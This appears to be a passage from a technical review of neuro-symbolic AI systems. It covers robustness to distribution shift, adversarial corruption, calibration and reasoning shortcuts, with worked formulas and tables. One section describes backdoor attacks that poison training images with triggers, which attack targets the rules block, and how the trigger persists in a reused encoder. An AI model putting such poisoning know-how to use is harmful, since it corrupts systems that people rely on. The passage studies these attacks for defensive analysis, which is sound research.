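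One test used questions about several photographs at once, such as "How many images have 2 bottles?" The experimenters placed each photograph in a new set of unrelated ones, asked the question about each set, and added up the answers. For yes-or-no questions, they counted "yes" if any answer was "yes". The combined answer should not change. On the yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of VisualBERT, an end-to-end model, fell from 72.1% to 52.5%. It answered "no" 93% of the time, apparently because that was usually the right answer in training for sets with many irrelevant photographs. The accuracy of the best neuro-symbolic system went from 70.9% to 70.8%.

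This stability comes partly from the architecture. The neuro-symbolic system makes a separate scene graph for each photograph, so other photographs cannot affect its output for that one. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the output accurate. On the counting questions, the system scored 49.0% both before and after the change. When the experimenters gave it perfect scene graphs, it scored over 99%.

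In another test, the experimenters replaced an object in the question with a different one. The accuracy of VinVL, the strongest end-to-end model, fell from 89.1% to 73.3%, while that of the best neuro-symbolic system fell from 74.3% to 74.1%. Despite its much smaller drop, the neuro-symbolic system was only 0.8 points more accurate than VinVL on the altered questions.

The neuro-symbolic systems also lost less performance on new combinations of familiar phrases, but only after Zhu and colleagues revised the symbolic operations. For example, the systems had to answer "Is the child sitting on a branch or a swing?" after training on simpler questions about the same things. The original program language had a special operation for choosing between two names, which did not occur in training, so the language model could not produce it. A symbolic system can recombine only parts that its designers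 have separated, so the researchers split such operations into reusable parts and reduced their number from 33 to 17.

However, neuro-symbolic systems transferred less well between benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues trained systems on one collection of questions and tested them on another. The end-to-end models lost more than 10% of their accuracy in moving between the two collections, GQA and VQA, and the neuro-symbolic systems, which were moved only from GQA to VQA, did even worse. GQA supplies a program for each question, while VQA has questions written by people and no programs. Even within GQA, the names in the program and the scene graph failed to match in 9.5% of the validation examples. The program might mention a "bird" where the scene graph had a "parrot", so the developers built a dictionary from the training data to connect them. The dictionary, and the program language itself, probably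 fit questions from elsewhere less well.

*Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is more controlled. It uses rendered 3D scenes of cars, buses, bicycles and other vehicles, and changes one thing at a time: how visually complex the objects are, how many redundant words the questions contain, how rare some colours and vehicles are, or which colours go with which vehicles. For example, a system that has seen red bicycles and blue cars may then be tested on blue bicycles.

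Every existing system tested performed worse under the shifts. Those that worked through a question step by step handled redundant words better, and NSVQA, which keeps perception and reasoning fully separate, handled changes in concept frequency better. The end-to-end models were more robust to visual complexity. This is roughly what one would expect if a reasoning layer protects reasoning but not perception.

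The best overall system in the study was a new version of NSVQA built by Li and colleagues. The original picks the most likely label for each object and treats it as certain. The new version keeps the probabilities, multiplies them across the steps of the program, and chooses the answer with the highest total. It outperformed the other systems on three of the four kinds of shift. Li and colleagues were testing their own method, but the result agrees with the calculation in the driving example, where a system that discards its uncertainty too early drives on when it should stop. Some of the robustness of neuro-symbolic systems may therefore depend on how their neural and symbolic parts are connected.

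### Rules that are true by construction

All these results come from tasks in which somebody already had the correct rule. In the three small tasks, Chen compiled into VLC the same rule that produced the correct answers, so a perfect reading of the image would guarantee a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues checked their divided-up photograph questions by running the correct programs on the correct scene graphs, and got 100%. Such experiments are a good way to isolate the effect of a changed input on a system that has the right rule, but they cannot show how often engineers would have the right rule outside the laboratory. The closest test of that was transfer to questions written by people, where the neuro-symbolic systems did worse.

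The experimenters also chose the shifts, and their choice affects which system does better. Adding digits makes the reasoning harder, and adding visual complexity makes perception harder, whereas a real change of conditions usually makes both harder. Chen therefore limits the findings to tasks with explicit rules and controlled shifts.

### Damaged and manipulated inputs

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tests systems under shifts that developers can expect, such as fog on a lens or noise in a recording, and under attacks that search for the small change to an input that does the most harm. For each task, it compares two trained systems with the same kind of network at the front, one that produces the answer with learned layers and one that uses a logic program. The logic programs run in Scallop, a software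 library that applies them to a network's probabilities and lets the training signal pass back through them.

The table gives each system's accuracy on normal inputs and the share of that accuracy it lost. The ranges come from varying how many possible explanations of an answer Scallop considers.

| Task | Normal accuracy: network / with rules | Lost under attack: network / with rules | Lost to corruption: network / with rules |
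|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 98% / 98% | 18% / 7% | 48% / 35% |
| Counting 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% / 98–99% | 31% / 7–9% | 28% / 13–15% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 77% / 71–72% | 97% / 94–97% | 20% / 19–22% |
| Leaf species | 86% / 81–85% | 60% / 68–79% | 30% / 28–30% |
| Spoken words | 86% / 85–88% | 66% / 81–87% | not reported |
| Connected dots (Pathfinder) | 73% / 73% | 71% / 97–99% | not reported |

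The rules clearly helped with arithmetic and counting. On the sum of three digits, the plain network and the system with rules started level, and the system with rules kept more of its accuracy, although corruptions such as fog and motion blur still reduced it from 98% to about 63%. The study's most dramatic result, on a sum of five digits, is less convincing because the plain network was right only 28% of the time before the attack and so had never learned the task. Under attack, it lost 99% of that accuracy, while the systems with rules lost 10 to 11% of theirs.

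On the other tasks, the rules made little difference or made things worse. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, Richards and colleagues wrote a table of 11 concepts such as "has wheels" and "has retractable claws". The system with rules was less accurate on normal pictures. Corruption reduced both systems' accuracy by similar proportions, so the system with rules was less accurate on corrupted pictures too.

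The table's content may be part of the reason. A cat's retractable claws are rarely visible in a small photograph. The only difference between "deer" and "horse" in the table is that deer have antlers, so a correctly described female deer counts as a horse. To classify a female deer correctly, the network has to predict antlers that are not there. "Antlers" then becomes another name for "deer", and the rule adds nothing. The addition rule is different because it replaces a calculation that is hard for a network to learn with one that is always correct.

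Pathfinder, in which the system has to decide whether a path connects two dots, produced the worst result. Richards and colleagues plotted the concepts and found that the networks signalled the answer by switching a single dot on or off instead of tracing paths. The logic program then passed that answer on. Accuracy did not reveal this reasoning shortcut, since both designs scored about 73%, but the researchers could see it directly by inspecting the concepts. However, the system was easier to attack than the plain network, so in this case the design made the system easier to check without making it more robust.

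### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may not need to search for harmful inputs later. In a backdoor attack, the network learns to behave normally unless an input contains a hidden mark, called the trigger, which makes it produce an output the attacker chose. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) examined whether written rules stop this by comparing plain networks with DeepProbLog, a probabilistic neuro-symbolic predictor, using the same image encoder for both. The attacker could change training images and their final labels but not the rules.

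On the same kind of driving task that Chen used, one attack was designed to make the system output "forward" and "stop" together. It succeeded against the plain network in 42% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the type of trigger. It never succeeded against DeepProbLog, because the validity guarantee excludes this output: the rules forbid the combination for every concept vector.

The zero success rate is less impressive than it looks, because a simple filter on the plain network's outputs would also block "forward" with "stop", a combination that is wrong whatever the image shows. A dangerous attacker would more likely choose an output that is sometimes right. When the target was "forward" alone, the attacks succeeded in 59% to 97% of cases against DeepProbLog and in 51% to 98% against the plain network. The rules don't prevent this because they allow a car to move forward if the light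 is green, and the trigger only has to make the encoder detect a green light.

Rules give more protection than a filter could when the answer also depends on something the attacker cannot alter. In the addition task, the system reads one digit from an image and adds a number that it receives separately. If the attacker wants the answer 13 and the trigger makes the encoder read every digit as a 5, the attack succeeds only when the other number is 8, about one time in ten. Corallo and colleagues define a target's reachability as the highest such proportion across the digits a trigger could produce. Reachability limits how often a trigger that always produces the same concept can succeed, and a developer can estimate it from the rules before training anything. Attacks on this system succeeded at most about 10% of the time in the addition task, while most attacks on the plain network succeeded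 more than 80% of the time.

In the multiplication task, DeepProbLog's resistance to attack depended on which wrong answer the attacker wanted. No two digits multiply to 13, so attacks aimed at 13 never worked. But any number times zero is zero, so an attacker who wanted the answer 0 only had to make the encoder read a 0, and the effective triggers succeeded in 91% to almost 100% of cases.

When an attacker would accept any wrong answer, the rules offered little protection in most tasks. On the addition task, the effective triggers still caused errors in 83% to 93% of cases with DeepProbLog, because a misread digit leads to a valid but wrong sum. Multiplication was the exception, with attack success rates of 1% to 52%, compared with 80% to 91% for the plain network. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible outputs, which makes it harder for the attack to find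 a consistent set of wrong answers that the rules allow.

Even where the attack failed, the encoder had learned the trigger. Images containing it formed a separate cluster in the encoder's internal representation, and with small amounts of poisoned data this cluster appeared earlier in DeepProbLog than in the plain network. The rules only stopped the trigger from affecting the output. Advocates of the design hope to reuse encoders with different rules. If a developer does this with an encoder whose original rules happened to block the attack, the backdoor remains in the encoder, and the new rules may not block it.

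## Why does accuracy fall when the rules are exact?

In most of these experiments, accuracy fell when conditions changed even though the rules were correct and the software applied them exactly. All the errors in those experiments came from perception. How much accuracy falls also depends on the rule, because some rules turn almost every misread concept into a wrong answer, while others still give the right answer despite most misreadings.

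### Every wrong answer needs a wrong concept

Let c* be the true concepts of a scene and ĉ the concepts that the extractor reports. If the rules are right for the task, the correct output is β(c*), while the system outputs β(ĉ). Whenever ĉ equals c*, the two are the same, so a wrong output requires at least one wrong concept:

P(wrong output) ≤ P(at least one wrong concept)

Task error is therefore at most concept error, provided that an image counts towards concept error if any of its concepts is wrong. This holds in snow, in a new city and under attack, because the derivation assumes nothing about where the images come from. But the developer still has to establish a limit on concept error to get a limit on task error.

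Systems that add up probabilities can choose an action that conflicts with the most probable concept vector, so the action can be wrong even when that vector is right. For these systems, the inequality holds if ĉ is the vector the system reports with its action.

Chen checked the inequality by taking the true concepts of the test images, flipping each one with a fixed probability, and running the compiled rules on the result. With no flips, every output was right. With more flips, both accuracies fell, but task accuracy never dropped below concept accuracy. A correct circuit had to produce these results, so the experiment mainly tests the software.

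Prism uses a language model to apply the rules, so its reasoning is not exact. On seven-digit addition, it read all the digits correctly in about 52% of images, much like VLC, but got only 30.7% of the sums right. Reasoning errors must therefore have lowered its accuracy by at least 21 points. Developers can use the same comparison to find which part of a system is at fault, because task accuracy below concept accuracy always means there are errors in the reasoning or the rules.

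Better rules cannot make up for information that perception has lost. Suppose the extractor gives the same concept probabilities for a dark, empty crossing and a dark crossing with a pedestrian. The reasoning layer must then output the same action for both, which is wrong for one of them. The Sudoku systems that repaired misread digits could do so because the other digits still carried information about the misread one. The driving rule does not link a pedestrian to the other concepts in this way.

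The number of concepts also affects accuracy. The chance that at least one concept is wrong is never more than the sum of the individual error rates, whether or not the errors are related. To keep task error below 1% using this bound, a developer would need an average error rate below 0.05% for each of the 21 concepts in Chen's driving test. With independent errors and 95% accuracy on each concept, all 21 would be right in only 34% of images. Chen's trained extractor got all 21 right about as often, so it may have been quite accurate on each concept separately.

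### Addition, OR and XOR

A single misread digit always changes the sum. Two errors can cancel, as when the extractor reads a 3 above a 4 as a 4 above a 3, but this is rare. In Chen's addition task with three-digit numbers, the pretrained extractor had a concept accuracy of 54.49% and VLC had a task accuracy of 54.62%. With seven-digit numbers, both figures were 52.06%.

Chen never explicitly defines concept accuracy, but given these numbers, it must be the share of images in which every concept is right. If 54.49% were the accuracy per digit and errors were independent, all six digits would be right in under 3% of images, and it would hardly be possible for more than half of the sums to be correct.

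With the driving rule, "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", fewer concept errors lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the extractor is wrong about each of the two concepts 10% of the time, independently, so it makes at least one mistake in 19% of scenes. If both a pedestrian and a red light are present, the car wrongly goes only when the extractor misses both, which happens 1% of the time. If just one is present, the car wrongly goes 9% of the time, because when the extractor misses it, a false report of the other sometimes still makes the car stop. If neither is present, any mistake causes a needless stop, so the task error is the full 19%. Moving from busy streets to empty ones can therefore more than double the task error with the same extractor, even though needless stops are less dangerous than failures to stop.

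XOR is stranger. One misread digit flips the answer, a second flips it back, and a third flips it again, so the output is right exactly when the number of errors is even. Suppose the extractor reads each of m digits correctly with probability p, independently, and let q = 1 − p. Expanding (p + q)^m gives the probabilities of every possible number of errors, which add up to 1. Expanding (p − q)^m gives the same terms with a minus sign on the odd ones. Adding the two expansions removes the odd terms and doubles the even ones, so

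XOR accuracy = (1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

For any per-digit accuracy p between 0.5 and 1, the probability of getting the XOR right shrinks towards one half as the row gets longer. A reader with 99% accuracy per digit would get the XOR of a hundred digits right only 57% of the time.

Chen's results allow a test of this formula. If errors are independent, the share of images with every digit right is p^m, so the m-th root of the concept accuracy gives p. For seven digits, a concept accuracy of 48.76% implies p ≈ 0.90. Chen reports the concept and task accuracies in the table but not the predictions, which are calculated here from the paper's figures.

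| Digits | Extractor | Every digit right | Predicted XOR accuracy | Reported XOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | pretrained | 97.10% | 97.1% | 97.37% |
| 5 | pretrained | 64.50% | 69.9% | 72.78% |
| 7 | pretrained | 48.76% | 60.9% | 60.31% |
| 3 | fine-tuned | 99.80% | 99.8% | 99.80% |
| 5 | fine-tuned | 88.39% | 88.9% | 90.54% |
| 7 | fine-tuned | 74.90% | 77.7% | 83.77% |

The formula works well for the pretrained extractor. If misread rows produced random answers, seven-digit accuracy would have been about 74%. Actual accuracy was much lower because many misread rows contained an odd number of errors, which always gives the wrong answer.

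For the fine-tuned extractor on seven digits, the prediction is six points too low. About 35% of the misread rows still gave the right answer, compared with the 11% expected if errors were independent. So the errors must have come in even numbers more often than chance would produce. This may be because the model sometimes swaps two neighbouring digits, which makes two errors at once if they differ.

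Most of the fall to 60% happened because the digits were read less accurately in longer rows. The implied accuracy per digit fell from 99.0% in rows of three to 90.2% in rows of seven. If it had stayed at 99.0%, the formula would give about 94% for rows of seven, so the longer calculation alone explains a loss of less than four points.

### When the answers look better than the concepts

When the shape task went from five to seven objects, the pretrained extractor's concept accuracy (the share of images in which it got every shape and colour right) fell from 72.97% to 62.43%, but VLC's task accuracy rose slightly, from 89.97% to 92.21%. A developer who monitored only the answers would have missed the extractor's decline.

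Part of the explanation is that the answer is "false" whenever two objects of the same shape have different colours. An image with several of these clashes stays "false" even if the extractor gets one colour wrong. How much this helps depends on how many test images are "false". If shapes and colours were chosen at random, about 46% of three-object images would be "true", but only about 1% of seven-object images. A program that always answered "false" would then score about 99% on seven objects, well above VLC.

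Chen does not report whether the labels were balanced. The images come from rsbench, a generator that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. One of its settings produces equal numbers of "true" and "false" examples. Indirect evidence suggests that Chen's three-object test set was balanced, since ViperGPT scored 50.2% on it both after the objects changed to unfamiliar colours and after they changed to unfamiliar shapes. A system that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on a balanced set.

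If the seven-object set was also balanced, clashes cannot explain the whole gap. Misreading a "true" image usually creates a clash, which leads to a wrong answer. If "true" and "false" images were equally hard to read, somewhat more than half of the misread images should still have led to the right answer, but 79% did. Perhaps "true" images are easier to read because their objects are more alike. The model may also have listed the right objects in a different order, which doesn't affect the rule but could count as a concept error. Either way, 92.21% is weak evidence of how VLC would do on a rule that needed the exact number of red circles.

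### What training on concepts achieved

Errors enter through the extractor, so the obvious remedy is to improve it. Chen did this by fine-tuning it on the labelled three-object images. On images with seven objects, concept accuracy rose from 48.76% to 74.90% for XOR and from 62.43% to 85.75% for shapes. Chen suggests that the features used to recognise concepts are more stable across conditions than those used for reasoning.

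Addition fits this suggestion less well. Fine-tuning raised concept accuracy from 54.49% to 86.46% on three-digit numbers, but only from 52.06% to 53.07% on seven-digit ones. If errors are again assumed to be independent, accuracy per digit rose from about 90% to 98% on the short numbers and barely changed from 95% on the long ones. The extractor apparently improved at recognising digits in the training layout without improving much at recognising digits in other layouts.

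A larger extractor also helped. In Chen's tests with five objects or digits, increasing the vision-language model from 3 to 32 billion parameters improved concept accuracy by 13% on addition, 19% on XOR and 58% on shapes, and task accuracy rose too. In the driving test, the pretrained extractor never got all 21 concepts right, so all of the trained extractor's success came from fine-tuning. Chen could measure these gains only because the shifted images had labels. To guarantee predictable behaviour, we would need to know in advance how well an extractor will do in conditions for which nobody has labelled any images.

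### What learning theory allows

The extractor is an ordinary learned classifier, so the theory of training in one domain and using the result in another applies to it. Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known limit in 2010, and *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) restates it. With λ for the last term, it reads

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

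S, the source domain, represents the training conditions, and T, the target domain, represents the conditions of use. H is the set of classifiers that training could produce, and h is any one of them. In the driving example, S could be sunny images, T could be snowy images, and h could be the part of the extractor that detects pedestrians.

The source error ε_S(h) is the share of sunny images on which h is wrong about pedestrians. Developers can measure it on labelled images, and training usually makes it small.

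The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two domains are by comparing how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree in each. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs, between a pair's disagreement rate in sunshine and its rate in snow. Estimating it requires images from both domains but no labels. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) says that it can still be hard to estimate, because it involves a search over all pairs.

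The joint error λ is the smallest total error on both domains that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is zero if the correct labelling is the same in both domains and H contains a classifier that produces it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring this term usually requires some labelled images from the target domain.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In snow, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in snow than in sunshine. In sunshine, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

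A developer could apply the bound to every concept and add the results to get an upper limit on the whole system's task error. The reasoning layer adds nothing to that sum, which is a benefit of exact rules. However, a large neural network is flexible enough that H probably contains pairs of classifiers that agree on nearly all sunny images and disagree on nearly all snowy ones. Half the divergence would then be close to 1, and the bound would permit an error rate of 100%.

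The problem extends beyond this formula's looseness. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* also covers impossibility theorems, which show that covariate shift together with a small joint error is not enough for successful learning. For example, two networks might agree on every sunny image and disagree on every snowy one, with one of them always right. The joint error is then zero, but both networks fit the labelled sunny images equally well, and the unlabelled snowy images give no reason to prefer either network.

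Covariate shift with a small divergence isn't enough either. Suppose H contains only "always report a pedestrian" and "never report a pedestrian", every training image contains a pedestrian, and no image in deployment does. The two classifiers disagree on every image in both domains, so the divergence is zero. Training picks "always", which makes no errors on the source and is wrong on every target image. The joint error is 1. A small class of classifiers can reduce the divergence, but it may contain no classifier that works in both domains.

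*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a stronger negative result about representations, which are the summaries of an input, such as concept vectors, that a system uses for prediction. If a method chooses a representation from the training domain alone, and that representation is useful in some non-trivial target domain, there are infinitely many other target domains in which it does worse than a constant that ignores the input. Under covariate shift, the correct answer for an image is the same in both domains, but this doesn't determine the correct answers for images that never occur in training.

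A neuro-symbolic system's rules still hold on the target distribution, but they may not give it the information it needs to recognise concepts there. The driving rule relates concepts to actions and doesn't specify what a pedestrian looks like in snow. If the extractor swapped "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" on all snowy images, every output would still satisfy K. Sudoku rules exclude more readings, but if a new font made a network read every 1 as a 3 and every 3 as a 1, all its boards would still obey the rules.

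These theorems describe the worst case, and real snow isn't chosen to cause errors. They rule out a guarantee of correctness under every possible shift, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to limit the shifts it covers. An extractor can still perform well without one, as Chen's often did.

One restriction is that conditions change only in how common they are. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes importance weighting as a standard strategy under covariate shift. This method weights each training image in proportion to p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. Weighting can prepare a car for a winter with more snow than the training data, but not for snow if the training data had none, because the ratio would require dividing by zero.

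A developer can also restrict the shift to a known transformation, such as a rotation of up to ten degrees, and generate rotated images for training and testing. Or the developer can design the system to remove the shift before it reaches the network. If software cuts a row of seven digits into separate pictures, each picture looks like those from a row of three, and the divergence for the digit reader is zero. By Chen's figures, that would raise accuracy on seven-digit XOR by more than 30 points. However, the software has to separate the digits correctly, and ViperGPT, which examined objects one by one, scored below chance on that task.

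### Overconfident concepts

A reasoning layer that works with probabilities depends on both the concepts and their probabilities being right. An extractor is calibrated if, for example, concepts it gives a probability of 0.9 are present 90% of the time. It is overconfident if its probabilities are more extreme than its error rate justifies. A network calibrated on familiar images can become overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

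Suppose a fair estimate for a snowy scene is 0.3 for a red light and 0.3 for a pedestrian, which would make the car stop, but the extractor outputs 0.02 for each. The layer multiplies 0.98 by 0.98 and gets a probability of 0.96 for going, so the car goes. A safeguard that slows the car when this probability is below 0.95 would not activate.

Long calculations magnify the problem. Suppose an extractor assigns 0.99 to each digit it reports but is right only 90% of the time, with independent errors. For the XOR of seven digits, the layer would calculate a 93% chance that its answer is right, when the real chance is about 60%. For the sum of two seven-digit numbers, it would calculate about an 87% chance that all fourteen digits are right, when the real chance is 23%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic rather than Chen's system, because VLC passes on firm readings instead of probabilities.

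Developers can correct the extractor's overconfidence by adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right on labelled images. But this correction is fitted to the conditions in which they collected those images, so it can fail after a new shift.

Even a correct rule can do harm when a probability is badly wrong. Suppose the light is red and there is certainly no pedestrian. The extractor assigns the red light a probability of 0.9, but glare makes it assign the green light 0.999. Under the original K, "stop" has a probability of 0.9. With the added rule that red and green never appear together, red alone has a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, green alone has 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999, and neither has 0.0001. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "stop" is less than 1%, and the car drives through the red light.

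## Can a system obey the rules while its concepts mean the wrong thing?

When the rules are right, correct concepts always lead to a correct output, but a system can also give the correct output for every training image when its concepts are wrongly grounded. The error may go unnoticed until the rule changes or familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

### The ambulance

Suppose the car's developers train it only on images paired with the right action. The network learns to report "red light" whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never to report "pedestrian". Under K, the car stops for red lights and pedestrians, and goes when there is neither. Every action is correct, so training has no error to fix. More images of the same kind would not help, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the faulty network gets those right too. For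 the same reason, a high score on a test set does not rule out the fault.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine this extractor being reused in an autonomous ambulance. A new rule lets the ambulance cross red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps out, but the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian. The reasoning layer applies the new rule correctly and derives "go", so the ambulance drives at the pedestrian.

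Other shortcuts behave differently under the new rule. The table shows the action that results from each of three extractors in an emergency, all of which produce perfect driving under the original K.

| Scene | Correct action | Reports both as "red light" | Reports both as "pedestrian" | Swaps the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | go | go | stop | stop |
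| Pedestrian only | stop | go | stop | go |
| Both | stop | go | stop | stop |

The extractor that classifies everything as a pedestrian would only make the ambulance late, but the other two would make it hit people. A developer can't tell from the original training data which of the three the network has learned, or whether it has learned the intended concepts instead.

### From true concepts to reported concepts

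The theory of reasoning shortcuts leaves out the images and compares true concepts directly with reported ones. Let g be the true concepts of a scene. The map α takes true concepts to reported ones, and α(g) is the extractor's average output over all images whose true concepts are g. If the extractor always reports the same concept vector for images with the same true concepts, α is deterministic. If the extractor has the intended grounding, α is the identity map, so α(g) = g.

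With the reasoning layer β, the system's output for a scene is β(α(g)), while the correct output is β(g). Training on outputs can therefore enforce only this condition:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training

A map that meets the condition is admissible. A reasoning shortcut is any admissible map other than the identity.

In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues state the assumptions behind this account: the correct output depends on the image only through its true concepts, each image determines those concepts unambiguously, and K gives exactly one output for each concept vector. Real driving data violate these assumptions when, for example, a van hides the pedestrian. But the assumptions make the result more troubling, because they mean that shortcuts can arise even without noise, bad labels or faulty rules.

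### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved that the number of admissible deterministic maps is

N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training]

The sum runs over every deterministic map the network could implement, and the bracket is 1 for an admissible map and 0 otherwise. The identity is always admissible if the network can implement it, so the number of shortcuts is N − 1. A task admits deterministic shortcuts whenever N > 1.

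The number of maps depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data and what the network can implement. This count applies when the developer trains only for correct outputs. A different training objective could exclude some of the maps.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a simpler formula for the case where the training data contain every combination and the network can implement any map. Let n_y be the number of concept vectors that lead to output y. Each of those vectors can go to any of the n_y vectors with the same output, so

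N = Π_y (n_y)^(n_y)

where Π means that the terms for all the outputs are multiplied together.

XOR with two binary digits is small enough to work out in full. There are four pairs of digits, and a map can send each pair to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. A map is admissible only if it leaves the XOR of every pair unchanged.

| True digits | XOR | Digits the network may report |
|---|---|---|
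| 00 | 0 | 00 or 11 |
| 11 | 0 | 00 or 11 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 or 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 01 or 10 |

With two choices in each of the four rows, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps are admissible. One is the identity, and the other 15 are shortcuts. For example, the network could report 00 for both 00 and 11, and 01 for both 01 and 10. It would then have computed the XOR itself and stored the answer in the second digit, so the reasoning layer would have nothing left to compute.

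The number falls sharply if the same network reads each digit separately. It then has only four options: copy the digit, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two always produce an XOR of 0, which is wrong for 01 and 10. Flipping turns 01 into 10 and 00 into 11, so the XOR stays correct. Only copying and flipping are admissible, and flipping is the only shortcut.

With three digits, the formula gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 admissible maps. But if the same network reads each digit separately, no shortcuts remain, because flipping all three digits also flips their XOR.

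The same formula applies to the driving rule. Six of the eight concept vectors lead to "stop" and two to "go", so there are 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 admissible maps and 186,623 shortcuts. Without the green light, which does not affect the action, three vectors lead to "stop" and one to "go", which gives 27 admissible maps and 26 shortcuts. Under the ambulance rule, 15 of these 26 shortcuts would make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another 8 would only make it stop needlessly at red lights, and the last 3 would not change its actions. One of those 3 reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, which is sometimes false but does not matter because the ambulance stops for the pedestrian anyway.

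These numbers are not probabilities, because training may favour some maps over others. To measure how often training leads to a shortcut, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained systems on every possible combination of concepts and kept 30 runs per method that fitted the data almost perfectly. In the three-digit XOR task, the network received the true digits as input, so misread images could not have caused any shortcuts. Every run with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks still learned one. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 97% of DeepProbLog runs, 83% of semantic loss runs and 100% of Logic Tensor Network runs learned a shortcut.

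When the researchers made the systems process each digit separately, the share dropped to zero in both tasks. The theory predicts this for addition as well, provided the same network reads both digits, because two 3s then add up to 6 only if the network reads each one as a 3.

Changing the reasoning method does not remove deterministic shortcuts. All these methods give the same output when the concepts are certain, so a map that is admissible for one is admissible for all.

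### When correct outputs are enough

For some tasks, training on outputs alone does produce the right concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves an identifiability theorem that gives the conditions. Under the assumptions above, any system that fits the training distribution as well as possible has the intended concepts if there are no deterministic shortcuts and its reasoning layer meets a further condition called extremality.

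Extremality is a condition on how a system predicts outputs when its network splits its probability between two concept vectors that lead to different outputs, such as a scene with a red light and an empty scene. The most likely output must then get a lower probability than it would from whichever single vector makes it more likely. A probabilistic predictor meets this condition. It gives "stop" a probability of 1 when the network is certain of a red light, but only 0.5 when the network splits its probability evenly between a red light and an empty scene. Splitting therefore lowers accuracy in training. Without extremality, a network that splits its probability could fit the data perfectly with wrong concepts, and a count of deterministic maps would not include it.

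The theorem is useful because a developer can sometimes show that the count is zero before training. But it applies only to a perfect fit to unlimited data, so a system that gets 95% of its outputs right may still have poor concepts. It also covers only images that could have occurred in training. If those never include snow, the theorem does not constrain what the extractor outputs in snow.

Marconato and colleagues also describe a result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) that applies to finite data. It assumes that the same network reads each of k digits separately, and that k copies of one digit never give the same output as k copies of another. Addition satisfies the second assumption, but two-digit XOR does not, because 00 and 11 both give 0. Under these conditions, concept error is at most about a constant times the k-th root of output error. For the sum of two digits, an output error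 of 0.01% would limit concept error to the order of 1%. So even in this favourable case, the outputs must be much more accurate than the concepts need to be.

### No output error, unlimited concept error

In 2024, Yang and others (not the group behind NeurASP) published a theorem on the unfavourable case. The survey restates it using two averages over the training distribution. The label risk is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the system gives to the correct output. The concept risk is the same average, but with p as the probability given to the true concept vector. According to the theorem, if the rules are permissive enough, some extractor has zero label risk and an arbitrarily large concept risk.

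There is "enough room" for the theorem to apply whenever the knowledge complexity is below its maximum. Knowledge complexity is the number of concept vectors that K rules out for the correct output, averaged over the training data. With eight concept vectors, the maximum is 7, reached when each output leaves only one possible vector. Under the driving rule, "stop" rules out two vectors and "go" rules out six, so the average is 4 if the two actions are equally common.

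In a scene that requires "stop", an extractor can give the true concept vector a probability of 0.001 and divide the rest among the other five vectors that lead to "stop". The system then stops with a probability of 1, so the label risk is zero, but the scene adds −log 0.001 ≈ 6.9 to the concept risk. If the true vector's probability is one in a million, the scene adds 13.8, and this amount has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero.

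"Unbounded" sounds worse than it is, because it comes from the logarithm and the share of wrong concepts cannot exceed 100%. The theorem also proves only that such an extractor exists, not that training will find it. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) notes that the same analysis relates the risk of a shortcut to the rules, the number of samples and the set of available networks.

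Neither risk involves a distribution shift, but the theorem still matters for new conditions because the limits from learning theory start from the concept error under training conditions. The theorem shows that, for most rule sets, a developer without concept labels cannot estimate that error from the accuracy of the outputs.

### Combinations missing from training

So far, the training data have contained every combination of concepts. If a combination is missing, the condition on α does not restrict what the network outputs for it. If the XOR training data lack the pair 11, for example, the other three pairs can still map to two pairs each, but 11 can map to any of the four, so there are 32 admissible maps instead of 16. Half of the 32 give the wrong XOR when 11 appears.

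The effect of leaving 11 out of the training data depends on the architecture. If one network reads each digit separately, copying and flipping are still the only admissible options, and both give the right XOR for 11. The training data included 1s, though never two together, and the network has to treat every 1 the same way.

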